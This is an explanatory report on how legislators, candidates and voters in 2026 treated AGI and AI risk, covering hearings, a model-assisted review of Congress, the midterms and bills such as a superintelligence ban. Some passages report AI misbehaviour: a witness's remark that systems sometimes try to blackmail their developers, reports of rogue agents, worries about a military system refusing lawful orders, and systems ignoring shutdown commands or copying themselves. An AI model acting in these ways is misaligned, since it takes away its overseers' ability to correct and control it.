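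Moran came closest to a usable distinction between today's AI and general AI. He said that programmers no longer write each rule a system follows and that AI may soon do its own research and development, sometimes in ways people can't control. Clark answered that you wouldn't want a system to design its own successor if it occasionally tries to blackmail you. Beall said the danger starts when an AGI-level system can build its successors, and Moran agreed that this was "a critical red line".

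A line based on whether a system can design a better version of itself without help has an advantage over Krishnamoorthi's definition because evaluators can test for that ability, though it is also a matter of degree. To apply his definition, a regulator would have to decide which human capabilities count, and an AI agent that writes software unsupervised might qualify on some lists and not on others. Moran agreed to the red line, but a moment later he said, "We have to win this race."

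Observers disagreed about how much the hearing showed. *Washington is waking up to AGI*, that week's Transformer newsletter, described a level of awareness that "would have been unthinkable just months ago", but acknowledged this might be wishful thinking. Congress was also considering a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation at the time. *Congress Asks Better Questions*, by thezvi, praised several of the questions but complained that most of the discussion assumed only beating authoritarian countries mattered.

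The transcript supports both of them. Members of both parties asked serious questions about AGI, but most members asked about something else. The witnesses also influenced the questions. Beall and Clark had both warned about uncontrolled AI in their opening statements, and Tokuda cited Beall's testimony when she raised the subject. The members were responding to an idea that witnesses had presented to them, like survey respondents who have just read a description of superhuman AI.

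### A review of every member of Congress

A review published online in January 2026, which cost a few hundred dollars, tried to measure how common these views are among all sitting members of Congress. It found that about 20 members took AGI seriously, less than 4% of the 535 voting members. It found no substantial public statements about AI from another 151, or 28%.

The author first had Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model, search the web for each member's statements on AI. A second model, GPT-4o, then read the results and scored each member on three scales: how seriously they took AGI, how worried they were about existential risk, and how much they focused on competition with China. On the China scale, 0 meant that China played no part in the member's views on AI, 50 that it was one factor among several, and 100 that it was the only one. Finally, the author compared the scores with a standard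 measure of how liberal or conservative each member is.

Taking AGI seriously had no visible connection with ideology. The reasons for doing so did, as we can see by counting the labels that the author gave to 21 named members:

| Main concern about AGI | Democrats and Bernie Sanders | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | 9 | 2 |
| Safety in part, or possibly | 1 | 2 |
| Losing a race with China | 1 | 6 |

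The two Republicans in the first row are Moran and Josh Hawley of Missouri. The one Democrat in the last row is Elissa Slotkin of Michigan, who has compared the questions AI raises with those raised by nuclear weapons. Nancy Mace, a South Carolina Republican, expresses the same view more clearly, saying that if the United States falls behind China, "all other risks will seem tame by comparison".

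Three of the members of Congress most concerned about safety have some technical training. Bill Foster of Illinois applied neural networks to particle physics in the 1990s, Ted Lieu of California has a computer science degree, and Don Beyer of Virginia enrolled in a master's programme in machine learning in his seventies. Their training may have convinced them of the danger, or it may just make them more willing to talk about AI. It isn't possible to determine which from public statements alone.

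### How far to trust the review

The quotations in the published summary are more reliable than the rest because the author checked every one. The author found few errors in the rest, although Claude made at least one minor mistake. The collected statements and the code are public, so anyone can check the results for a particular member.

The scores are weaker. The author spot-checked them and thought them reasonable but noisy, and some of the evidence behind the list of 21 is thin. Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican, is listed for saying that AI will probably be among the century's "most consequential technology transformations", which could easily refer to chatbots and factory robots. The entry for Dan Crenshaw of Texas rests on a 2023 podcast with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent voice on extinction from AI. Torres, who had told a House committee that the race for superintelligence should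 be the country's highest strategic priority, isn't on the list.

Mistakes like these matter because the group is small. About 360 members had made statements on AI but did not make the list. If GPT-4o wrongly gave a high score to 2% of them, that would add about seven names, or a third of the list, unless the author caught the errors. The estimate of "about 20" could therefore be off by a large proportion, even if the true number is still small. A better test would have two people read the statements of a random sample of members, without seeing the scores, and compare their judgements with GPT-4o's.

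A larger problem is that members who say nothing about AGI may still believe it is dangerous. Searching public statements is like asking an open-ended question, because it picks up only what members choose to bring up. Beyer has said that Congress can't ignore the end of humanity "even if there's just a one in a 1000 chance". A colleague who privately agreed, but who worked on farm policy and thought the subject would sound ridiculous at home, would be among the 151, as would a colleague who thought the whole idea was nonsense. The review shows how many members talk as if AGI matters, but not how many have considered the danger and rejected it.

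It also describes Congress before the events of 2026, including the reports of rogue AI agents that summer.

### The roundtable of April 2026

Ten months after the *Matrix* clip, members of a House Oversight subcommittee discussed an existing product, Anthropic's Mythos model, at a roundtable on April 16. Anthropic had recently restricted Mythos to selected customers because it appeared able to break into major institutions' computer systems. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), a news article reposted by Rep. Dave Min's office, reports that many members were openly anxious about such announcements.

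Most of the worries in the article are about AI already in use. James Walkinshaw, a Virginia Democrat, was alarmed that federal workers might be giving chatbots sensitive government data. William Timmons, a South Carolina Republican, asked whether it should be illegal for AI systems to make pornographic images of real people. Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat, raised AI's energy use and the military's use of AI in the war with Iran.

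Then Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, asked whether anyone on the panel believed that "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Robert Atkinson, who founded a technology think tank, answered, "I don't think it's going to kill us," but added that the government should seriously fund research on AI safety. Crane did not say whether he meant AI weapons, an arms race or a system that escapes human control, and Atkinson's answer could apply to any of the three.

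One of the other concerns shows how poorly the division between present and future AI fits the division between misuse and loss of control. John McGuire, a Virginia Republican, worried that an AI system might prevent American forces from using lethal force because the model had judged it immoral. That would be a loss of control, but it wouldn't take AGI. A fairly ordinary military system could do it. (Many people who worry about AI weapons would presumably be more worried by a system that never refused.)

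Burlison's remarks are another reason to doubt that he belongs on the January list. He called a company's automated factories the closest thing to *Star Trek* he had ever seen, and asked how congressional districts could attract AI firms.

Of the eight members the article describes, only Crane asked about anything like the "fears of 'destruction'" in its headline. Min, a California Democrat, feared "a revolution on our hands" if Congress did not prepare for AI's effects on people in members' districts. Maxwell Frost of Florida, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, had no faith in Congress to set sensible limits, and imagined looking back in ten years when "the house is on fire". Neither, as quoted, mentioned a machine more capable than people.

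### Trump, from "hoax" to guardrails

President Trump's statements in autumn 2026 show how a politician can change position on regulation without making clear what he believes about AGI.

On September 14, two days after Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei published an essay calling for slower development, Trump attacked the idea that AI needed new limits. RTL Today's *'I am the hoax buster'* (2026) quotes a post in which he ridiculed the prediction that robots would be "marching into our Cities, and getting rid of us all". According to ABC News, he also wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.

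Amodei had warned that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet. Trump avoided that warning by describing the danger as an army of robots. But he did not deny every risk, since in the same series of posts he took credit for stopping Anthropic from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things. If an AI company can do something bad enough for a president to step in, there is some danger, and the disagreement is about who should guard against it.

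Two weeks later, on September 29, Trump announced that he and the leaders of AI companies had signed a voluntary accord. The accord includes internal and external reviews of the technology, according to Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). On October 4 he created a task force called the "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its members include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and the Pentagon's chief technology officer, according to Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Trump said the group would keep America in the lead and protect the interests of all Americans. The parts of the announcement that the Associated Press quotes do not mention loss of control.

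Trump's tone softened further after the midterm elections. Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026), published on November 9, reports that he told CBS, "I don't mind guardrails," and was open to working on them with Democrats. He also said he did not want rules to put the United States in "a deep second position" behind China.

By calling the risk manageable, Trump admitted that it exists, which was a real change from "hoax". But he did not say which risk he meant. The same words could apply to scams and deepfakes, and Reuters notes that it was unclear what level of safeguards he would accept. He may also have changed his position more for political reasons than out of belief, since he now faced voters and technology executives who wanted limits. Only his focus on China stayed the same. In September he claimed that only China was happy about the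 "conspiracy" against AI, and in November he was still judging guardrails by their effect on the race with China.

### When "super intelligence" means all AI

On the day of the accord, Trump also signed an executive order to replace the term "artificial intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), which announces "the Era of Super Intelligence". The Associated Press describes this as an attempt to rebrand AI as "super intelligence".

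Researchers use "superintelligence" to distinguish hypothetical, far more capable AI from today's systems, but under the new name even a federal agency's chatbot would count as "super intelligence". Voters who hear that some members of Congress want to ban superintelligence may think those members want to ban ChatGPT, and opponents of the ban would have an incentive to encourage the misunderstanding.

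Pollsters now have a similar problem, because a poll that asks about superintelligence without defining it may instead measure what people think of Trump or of the AI on their phones. Bryson Gillette defined the term when it asked voters about it at the end of September 2026, so its respondents at least had the same description.

### Parliamentarians in Britain

British politicians disagree too. A House of Lords committee said fears for human existence were exaggerated, while other politicians have singled out superintelligence as a separate danger. ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns against superintelligence, has met individually with members of the UK, Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures and asked them to support binding rules for the most powerful AI systems. By December 2025, more than 100 had publicly done so. The campaign's statement treats superintelligent AI as a threat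 to national and global security, separate from the harms of today's products.

A hundred politicians is a lot for a subject that few voters rank highly, but it is well under a tenth of the roughly 1,700 members of the two Houses of Parliament and the three devolved legislatures. The American reviewer looked for statements that members had made on their own initiative and may have missed people who would agree if asked. ControlAI, by contrast, asked politicians for their support, so its list may include some who had not thought about superintelligence before the meeting and haven't mentioned it since. After more than 70 of these briefings, ControlAI reported in May 2025 that few of the politicians were up to date on AI or its risks.

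### What nobody has asked legislators

An anonymous survey could show what lawmakers privately believe. No published survey of legislators or their staff appears to separate AGI from current AI. Punchbowl News came closest when it polled senior congressional staff in April 2026, but it asked them what would matter to voters, not what they thought themselves, and it grouped AI with data centres.

A useful survey would define AGI, then ask each legislator how likely AI is to match human experts at most tasks within ten years, how likely such AI is to cause a catastrophe, and whether the greatest danger is misuse, loss of control or a Chinese lead. Even then, busy members often hand surveys to their staff, so some of the answers would come from young aides who use chatbots every day.

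## Which AI issues win political attention, and why?

Politicians don't always act on the AI issues that worry the most people. Most Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs, for example, but few laws protect workers from it. Fewer people worry about data centres, the buildings that house the computers AI runs on. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found in 2026 that 49% of adults opposed a new data centre in their area and 21% supported one. Yet in November, voters chose to restrict or ban data centres in almost every place that put the question on the ballot.

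### How an issue reaches the agenda

In the late 1970s the political scientist John Kingdon did 247 interviews with people working on federal health and transport policy. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), he concluded that governments are most likely to act when three things come together: a problem that officials have noticed, a workable proposal and a favourable political mood. Often the proposal exists first, and specialists refine it for years while someone Kingdon calls a policy entrepreneur waits for a chance to push it through.

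Some chances to win political attention come on a schedule, such as an election or a budget. Others follow sudden, rare and harmful events that the public and policymakers learn about at the same time, which Thomas Birkland calls "focusing events" in *After Disaster* (1997). Birkland compared oil spills, nuclear accidents, earthquakes and hurricanes, and found that the amount of damage did not determine the political response. After the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in 1989, environmental groups pressed for tougher rules, and in 1990 Congress passed an oil pollution law after failing to agree on one for more than a decade. Hurricanes often do far more damage, but they lead to less debate about new policy because few groups campaign about them between storms.

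An issue gets more political attention if it has visible victims, organised groups, a remedy that lawmakers can pass and an event that draws attention to it. The five AI issues below differ on all four.

| Issue | Visible victims | Organised groups | Ready remedy | Focusing event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data centres | Neighbours and people with rising electricity bills | Residents and environmental groups | Ban or limit construction | Each new local project |
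| Jobs | Few who can prove AI cost them a job | Unions | None widely agreed | No single event |
| Children and chatbots | Named teenagers | Bereaved parents and child-safety groups | Crisis protocols and age limits | Deaths and the lawsuits that followed |
| State powers over AI | None directly | AI companies on one side, state officials and consumer groups on the other | Add or remove one clause in a federal bill | Votes in Congress |
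| Superintelligence | None so far | Researchers, nonprofits and some AI company staff | Disputed, from audits to a ban | Reports of rogue agents in 2026 |

This kind of explanation is easy to fit to a success after the fact, since anyone who looks hard enough can find an event that came before a law. Failures are a better test, especially when an issue worries as many people as jobs do.

### Data centres

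On November 3, 2026, local ballots included 41 measures on data centres. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) reports that voters backed a restriction or a ban in all but one. Ohio had 21 of the measures. Conneaut and Defiance banned data centres that use more than 25 megawatts, while Granville and Piqua banned them outright. Carol, the invented payroll clerk in Ohio, could have voted directly on data centres if she lived in one of those towns, but she had no such vote on superintelligence.

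Opponents of data centers worry about noise and about electricity, water and land use. Supporters point to jobs and property tax revenue. People can weigh these effects without knowing anything about language models, and a town can act without waiting for Congress.

*Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) links the results to anger over utility costs and pollution, and to a campaign that Black environmental organisers had waged for years. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, has urged AI campaigners to take this approach more generally by joining movements for economic populism and choosing issues that affect people's everyday lives.

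The 40 victories overstate how unpopular data centres are nationally, because these measures presumably reached the ballot in places where opponents were already organised. But opposition extends beyond those places. Trapnell cites an October poll by Bowling Green State University in which 71% of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on new construction.

The cost of powering data centres has also drawn attention from national politicians. The Trump administration reportedly drafted a voluntary agreement under which AI companies would pay the full cost of generating power for their data centres, according to Transformer's *Alex Bores wants to fix Dems' AI problem*.

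Restrictions on data centres could slow the development of advanced AI even if nobody who votes for them is thinking about AGI. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026) quotes a Goldman Sachs warning that short-term bans could affect about 45% of the planned expansion in US data centre capacity. Developers could build elsewhere, so the effect on AI itself would probably be smaller. Still, people angry about their electricity bills may do more to slow the race to superintelligence than people who fear extinction.

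### Jobs

People who object to losing jobs to AI have no equivalent of the local ballot. Layoffs happen one company at a time, and an employer that replaces staff with software can blame weak sales. A laid-off worker may never know whether AI was the reason, which makes it hard to find victims to testify before a committee.

Unions are well organised and have tried to win laws that limit how employers use AI. In California they backed the "No Robo Bosses Act", which would have stopped employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or fire people. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in October 2025. The Teamsters, a union that represents truck drivers, twice persuaded the California legislature to pass bills requiring a human driver in heavy self-driving trucks, but Newsom vetoed them in 2023 and 2024.

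These bills would have affected particular uses of AI, not the general loss of work that most people expect. Many remedies have been proposed for that loss, such as retraining, a basic income, or taxes on automation, but there is no agreement on which to try. In November 2025, Senators Mark Warner, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, proposed that large employers report to the government how many people they lay off because of AI. Their bill would not prevent layoffs, although better figures could draw more attention to the people who lose their jobs.

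Jobs are therefore the clearest case in which wide concern and strong organisations produced little law. The issue lacks an agreed remedy and a moment when the damage becomes undeniable. Employers' opposition also matters, but it is not among the four conditions in the table.

### Children and chatbots

Concern about children's safety online is about as widespread as concern about jobs in Annenberg's surveys, but the harm to children has identifiable victims. Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son Sewell Setzer died after long conversations with a chatbot, sued the company Character.AI in 2024. Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in August 2025. The next month, Garcia and Raine's father testified before a Senate subcommittee.

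Within weeks, in October 2025, Newsom signed California's SB 243, which requires companies that run companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who talk about suicide and to remind children regularly that they are talking to a machine. The law also allows people who have been harmed to sue. The parents' campaign gave the bill publicity, but its sponsor, Steve Padilla, had introduced it in January, before Raine's death. This fits Kingdon's account, in which a proposal already exists when an issue gains attention.

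But visible victims did not guarantee a strict law. On the same day that Newsom signed the bill that required less of companies, he vetoed AB 1064, which would have kept children from using companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of certain harms. He said AB 1064 could amount to a total ban for minors.

### Who may regulate AI?

Since 2025, a great deal of political attention has gone to whether Congress should stop states from making their own AI rules, which lawyers call preemption, though few people who worry about AI are thinking about federalism.

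Voters mostly side with the states when asked. Only 16% of respondents to the AI Policy Institute's June 2026 survey wanted to stop states from regulating AI. But few people seem likely to choose a candidate on this question. Companies care much more, because 50 sets of rules could cost them more than one, and because a weak federal law could replace stronger state ones.

In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that included a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, said she had reached a compromise on the ban with Senator Ted Cruz of Texas. Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?* recounts that she abandoned it less than 24 hours later. She had concluded that it didn't sufficiently protect children and musicians. The Senate then removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. Concern about a present harm that voters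 recognise helped decide an obscure dispute over state powers.

Child safety continued to get special treatment. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also asked advisers to draft a federal law that would override state AI laws, except those on child safety.

Congress tried again in June 2026, when Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) describes a 269-page bill that would freeze state laws on AI development for three years in exchange for audits of the leading developers every six months. Labour unions, consumer advocates and House Democrats objected, some within hours. A safety group said the draft did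 too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

### What candidates said in the midterms

AI became a campaign issue in the midterm elections of November 3, 2026, in which Democrats won control of both houses of Congress. *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), a client briefing by the law firm WilmerHale, reports that candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, children's use of chatbots, and utility bills that voters blamed on data centres, all of which are present harms.

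Data centres got the most attention from Democrats. The party's House campaign committee posts messages online for outside groups to use in their advertisements. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) found that these messages mentioned AI and data centres in almost half of the key races, and focused particularly on Republicans who had backed tax breaks for developers. Technology and AI ranked sixth among topics by spending on Democratic advertising, just ahead of crime.

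According to a Semafor report quoted in Merchant's *A generative election* (2026), Democrats in more than 130 federal and gubernatorial races ran advertisements against technology companies or data centres. That is about a quarter of the roughly 500 such races held in 2026.

Sherrod Brown, who won a Senate seat in Ohio, called the Republican incumbent "the face of data centers" during the campaign. *Democrats Target AI, Data Centers, Elon Musk and Big Tech* (Hendrix, 2026) quotes his victory speech: "I do not work for data centers." Hendrix collected speeches that mentioned technology, so these examples don't show how often winners brought it up.

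Republicans also used the issue. Hashim and colleagues note that a super PAC supporting Trump attacked Democrats for their links to data centres. (Super PACs are political committees that can raise and spend unlimited money if they don't coordinate with candidates.) Florida's Republican attorney general advertised his lawsuit against OpenAI.

Extinction rarely came up in the campaign, but an advertisement in Montana featured the safety researcher Paul Christiano warning that AI might wipe out humanity.

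### How industry and safety groups fared

*AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) cites a tracker that put AI super PAC spending at $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. The argument was mostly between two networks. Leading the Future, whose biggest donors include OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, wants light regulation and a single national set of rules. Public First, which is not the London polling firm of the same name, wants stronger safeguards. It has received large donations from Anthropic, including $20 million to its affiliate Public First Action, as reported by Transformer.

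*What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes Leading the Future's plan to block state AI rules and make an example of the lawmakers who promote them. Its main target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had co-written the state's law on advanced AI and was running for Congress. In the June Democratic primary, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores came second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety.

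Both sides could claim victory, because industry donors had defeated Bores, their main target, but the seat went to someone with similar views on AI regulation. Bores' loss doesn't show that supporting regulation loses votes, since voters could choose another candidate who supported it.

In the general election, Leading the Future spent about $10 million, mostly on safe seats. The most it spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million in support of Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

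Hashim writes that safety PACs "won big", but Stan cites Fortune's finding that most Republicans backed by either network lost. In a year when Democrats gained seats almost everywhere, a PAC's success rate reflects how many Democrats it supported more than its influence. To measure the money's influence, researchers would have to compare candidates of the same party in similar districts, with and without AI money.

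### Did AI change votes?

In *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, published in Time, Chow (2026) wrote that anger over data centres helped fuel the Democratic victories. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* attributed them at least partly to growing anxiety about AI and technology. Hashim, however, concluded that AI decided people's votes only in some local races and ballot measures.

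Polling supports Hashim and colleagues, who report that in an October New York Times/Siena poll, less than 0.5% of voters named AI or data centres as the most important issue for their vote. Even if all of those voters had switched from the Republican to the Democrat over this issue, the gap between the candidates would have moved by less than one percentage point, since each switch changes the margin by two votes. That could decide a very close race, but not a national landslide.

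A Reuters/Ipsos poll the same month allows for a larger effect, because 3% of voters picked AI as the country's most important problem. By the same arithmetic, they could have moved the margin by at most six points. But many of them must have been Democrats already, and others would have voted Republican whatever they thought about AI.

Brad Carson, who leads Public First, argues that small groups of committed voters can still matter. He says politics is "about stitching together intense voters". Gun control and abortion have influenced elections without being the top issue for most people. The comparison with AI has limits, because those issues have divided voters between the parties over decades, whereas this summer half of adults agreed with neither party on AI.

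AI may also have influenced voters who didn't name it as an issue. A voter who blames a data centre for a high electricity bill may tell a pollster that the main issue is the cost of living. Democrats' spending on the subject suggests that their campaigns thought it worked, and campaigns test their messages carefully. However, they may have been testing how people react to rising bills and rich executives, and an advertisement about both doesn't show whether mentioning AI made any difference.

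The ballot measures are better evidence than any of these races because people voted on the subject itself. They show that AI's physical infrastructure can decide a local vote, but not whether fear of AGI can.

### A ban and an audit bill

Two bills introduced in the summer and autumn of 2026 take very different approaches to advanced AI. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes the FRONTIER Act as a shorter bill drawn from the Great American AI Act. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act followed two months later.

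| | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Introduced | September 23, 2026 | July 23, 2026 |
| Sponsors | Sen. Bernie Sanders (independent, Vermont) and Rep. Greg Casar (Democrat, Texas) | Rep. Jay Obernolte (Republican, California), with cosponsors from both parties |
| Main rule | No one may develop or deploy superintelligence | Large developers must assess catastrophic risks, accept independent audits and report serious incidents |
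| What decides who is covered | What an AI system can do | How large the developer is and how advanced its models are |
| Other advanced AI | A pause until a new federal department sets rules | Development continues under the new requirements |

The ban's name is misleading because its definition of superintelligence includes systems that only match people, which researchers would call AGI. The sponsors' summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, defines superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so. The Associated Press report *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) says the definition covers a system that "exceeds" human ability, which is closer to the usual meaning but narrower than the summary.

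The difference could decide whether the ban applies to products already on sale. Some technology executives say AGI has arrived. If a court agreed that a current model matches people across "a broad range" of tasks, its developer would be breaking the law. The libertarian magazine *Reason* made this objection in November 2026 and said in its headline that the ban would criminalise today's AI. The sponsors could answer it by setting a test for superintelligence that current models clearly fail, but they would have to agree on the test.

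The ban also covers any AI system that could plan and carry out the "disempowerment of humanity", including by overthrowing the US government. This could include misuse as well as loss of control, because the definition depends on what the system can do, not on who gives the orders.

Under the bill, a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would monitor advanced systems, supervise the removal of abilities such as ignoring a shutdown command, and oversee the destruction of any superintelligence. People who broke the ban could spend up to 20 years in prison, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty". The sponsors compare these penalties with those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

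Several AI company employees endorsed the bill. One of them, Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who was not speaking for the company, told the Associated Press that the most likely outcome of current development is an "existential catastrophe for humanity". Still, Cappelletti thought the bill was unlikely to pass in a Congress that couldn't agree on much milder rules. A majority of likely voters told Data for Progress that month that they supported a pause and a ban, so a lack of stated public support was not what stood in the bill's way.

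The FRONTIER Act doesn't need a definition of AGI. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes requirements that grow with the developer's size, including published descriptions of each model and plans for managing its risks. A regulator can much more easily check a company's size and whether it has published a plan than whether its model matches human thought. But size is only a rough guide to danger, since a small company might build a dangerous system.

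The bill would also set uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state laws, so it raises the dispute over whether federal law should preempt state law. People who think the national standards are too weak have reason to prefer no federal law. Hashim expects the new Congress to want a stronger bill with narrower limits on the states.

Neither bill has become law. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that House committees had approved 11 AI bills that summer, but none had reached a vote of the full House by September 17. Any bill that hasn't passed by early January expires with the current Congress, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

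### Laws that passed while few voters were watching

California, New York and the European Union all passed laws on the most powerful AI models before AI was a significant issue in national elections. The gap between concern about AI and acceptance of AGI risk therefore does not seem to keep AGI off the agenda, even if politicians have little to gain from a subject that so few voters rank highly.

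The European Union acted first. In April 2021, the European Commission proposed an AI Act that regulated particular uses of AI, such as hiring and policing, and had no separate rules for general-purpose models. ChatGPT appeared while governments and the European Parliament were still negotiating the law, and in December 2023 they agreed to add obligations for general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". The law presumes that a model poses this risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers must test these models, reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents. The law's introductory text lists loss of control among the dangers, including models that copy themselves or train other models.

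California's SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Its main duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, who must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and report critical safety incidents to the state. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The incident could be a model helping someone make a biological weapon or evading its developer's control, so the law covers both misuse and loss of control.

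New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after insisting on changes. The original bill would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. During the negotiations, Transformer reported that Hochul was trying to turn the bill into a version of SB 53. The final law dropped the prohibition and resembles SB 53, with a 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents.

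All three laws passed with very little public attention, so low salience doesn't make such laws impossible. Even in January 2026, just after Hochul signed the RAISE Act, hardly anyone told Gallup that technology was the country's main problem.

Low public attention may have made the two state AI laws weaker. The political scientist Pepper Culpepper argued in *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) that organised companies usually get their way on issues that voters ignore, because officials rely on them for expertise and face no penalty for listening. The history of the two laws fits this argument. California's SB 53 is the milder successor to SB 1047, which would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes. Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024 after much of the industry opposed it. New York's bill also lost its strictest rule late in the process.

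AI companies spend heavily on federal lobbying. In the third quarter of 2025, Meta spent $5.8 million and Nvidia $1.9 million, according to Transformer's *The AI midterms have already begun*. Anthropic and OpenAI each spent about $1 million, a record for both.

SB 243, the chatbot law that Newsom signed two weeks after SB 53, lets someone harmed by a violation sue the company. Under SB 53, only the state's attorney general can seek penalties for breaking the main safety rules. SB 243 may include a right to sue because people had already been harmed, but this is a rough comparison of two laws, and lawmakers may simply have found it easier to describe an injured chatbot user than someone injured by an inadequate safety plan.

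### Specialists and incidents

The demand for laws on advanced models may have come from advocacy groups, legislators and experts rather than voters. In California, SB 53 was sponsored by the nonprofits Encode and Economic Security California Action, along with the Secure AI Project, which works specifically on catastrophic risk. State senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed his earlier one, SB 1047. Newsom had asked a group of academics to study the subject, and their June 2025 report recommended more transparency and a system for reporting incidents. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 that September.

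Wiener is a good example of Kingdon's policy entrepreneur, as is Bores in New York. Each needed his colleagues' support and a governor's signature, but neither needed voters to care more about AGI than about grocery prices. Specialists had also reduced the request to something a governor could accept, since asking a company to publish a safety plan is much easier than asking it to stop.

Incidents played a smaller part in these laws. No AI system had caused anything close to the 50 deaths in SB 53's definition. ChatGPT's release changed the European negotiations but was not a disaster, so calling it a focusing event stretches Birkland's definition. It showed politicians what general-purpose models could do, and that was enough to reopen a draft they were already discussing. This suggests that an impressive product can sometimes draw political attention as a catastrophe would.

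The reports of rogue AI agents in summer 2026 are a closer fit. Sanders and Casar introduced their ban about a week after the news about OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, and 11 days after Dario Amodei's essay calling for slower development. Trump's voluntary accord with AI companies followed on September 29. The timing suggests the warnings made it easier to propose such measures, although the Sanders and Casar bill, which sets up a cabinet department, probably took longer than 11 days to write. The FRONTIER Act came before the September warnings, and its main ideas were already in the June draft.

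State laws have also created pressure for a federal law. After California passed SB 53, the Software & Information Industry Association, a trade group, said Congress should advance "a unified, national framework". Companies that might have preferred no rules on catastrophic risk now had a reason to want federal rules, because the alternative was different rules in each state. A state law few voters had heard of thus helped put regulation of the most powerful models on Congress's agenda.

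WilmerHale expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings on chip exports, the military's use of AI and how companies test their models before release. Before the election, Casar said Democrats would summon the heads of AI companies if they won the House. Hashim predicts a law in early 2027 that requires testing and approval of the most powerful models, a stronger measure than the FRONTIER Act.

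Such a bill would need 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, and WilmerHale counts 55 Democrats. It would also need Trump's signature. If it passes while 3% of voters or fewer call AI the country's main problem, even strict rules on advanced AI can become law without many voters making AI their priority. A defeat would be harder to interpret, because industry opposition or a veto could stop a bill that most voters support.
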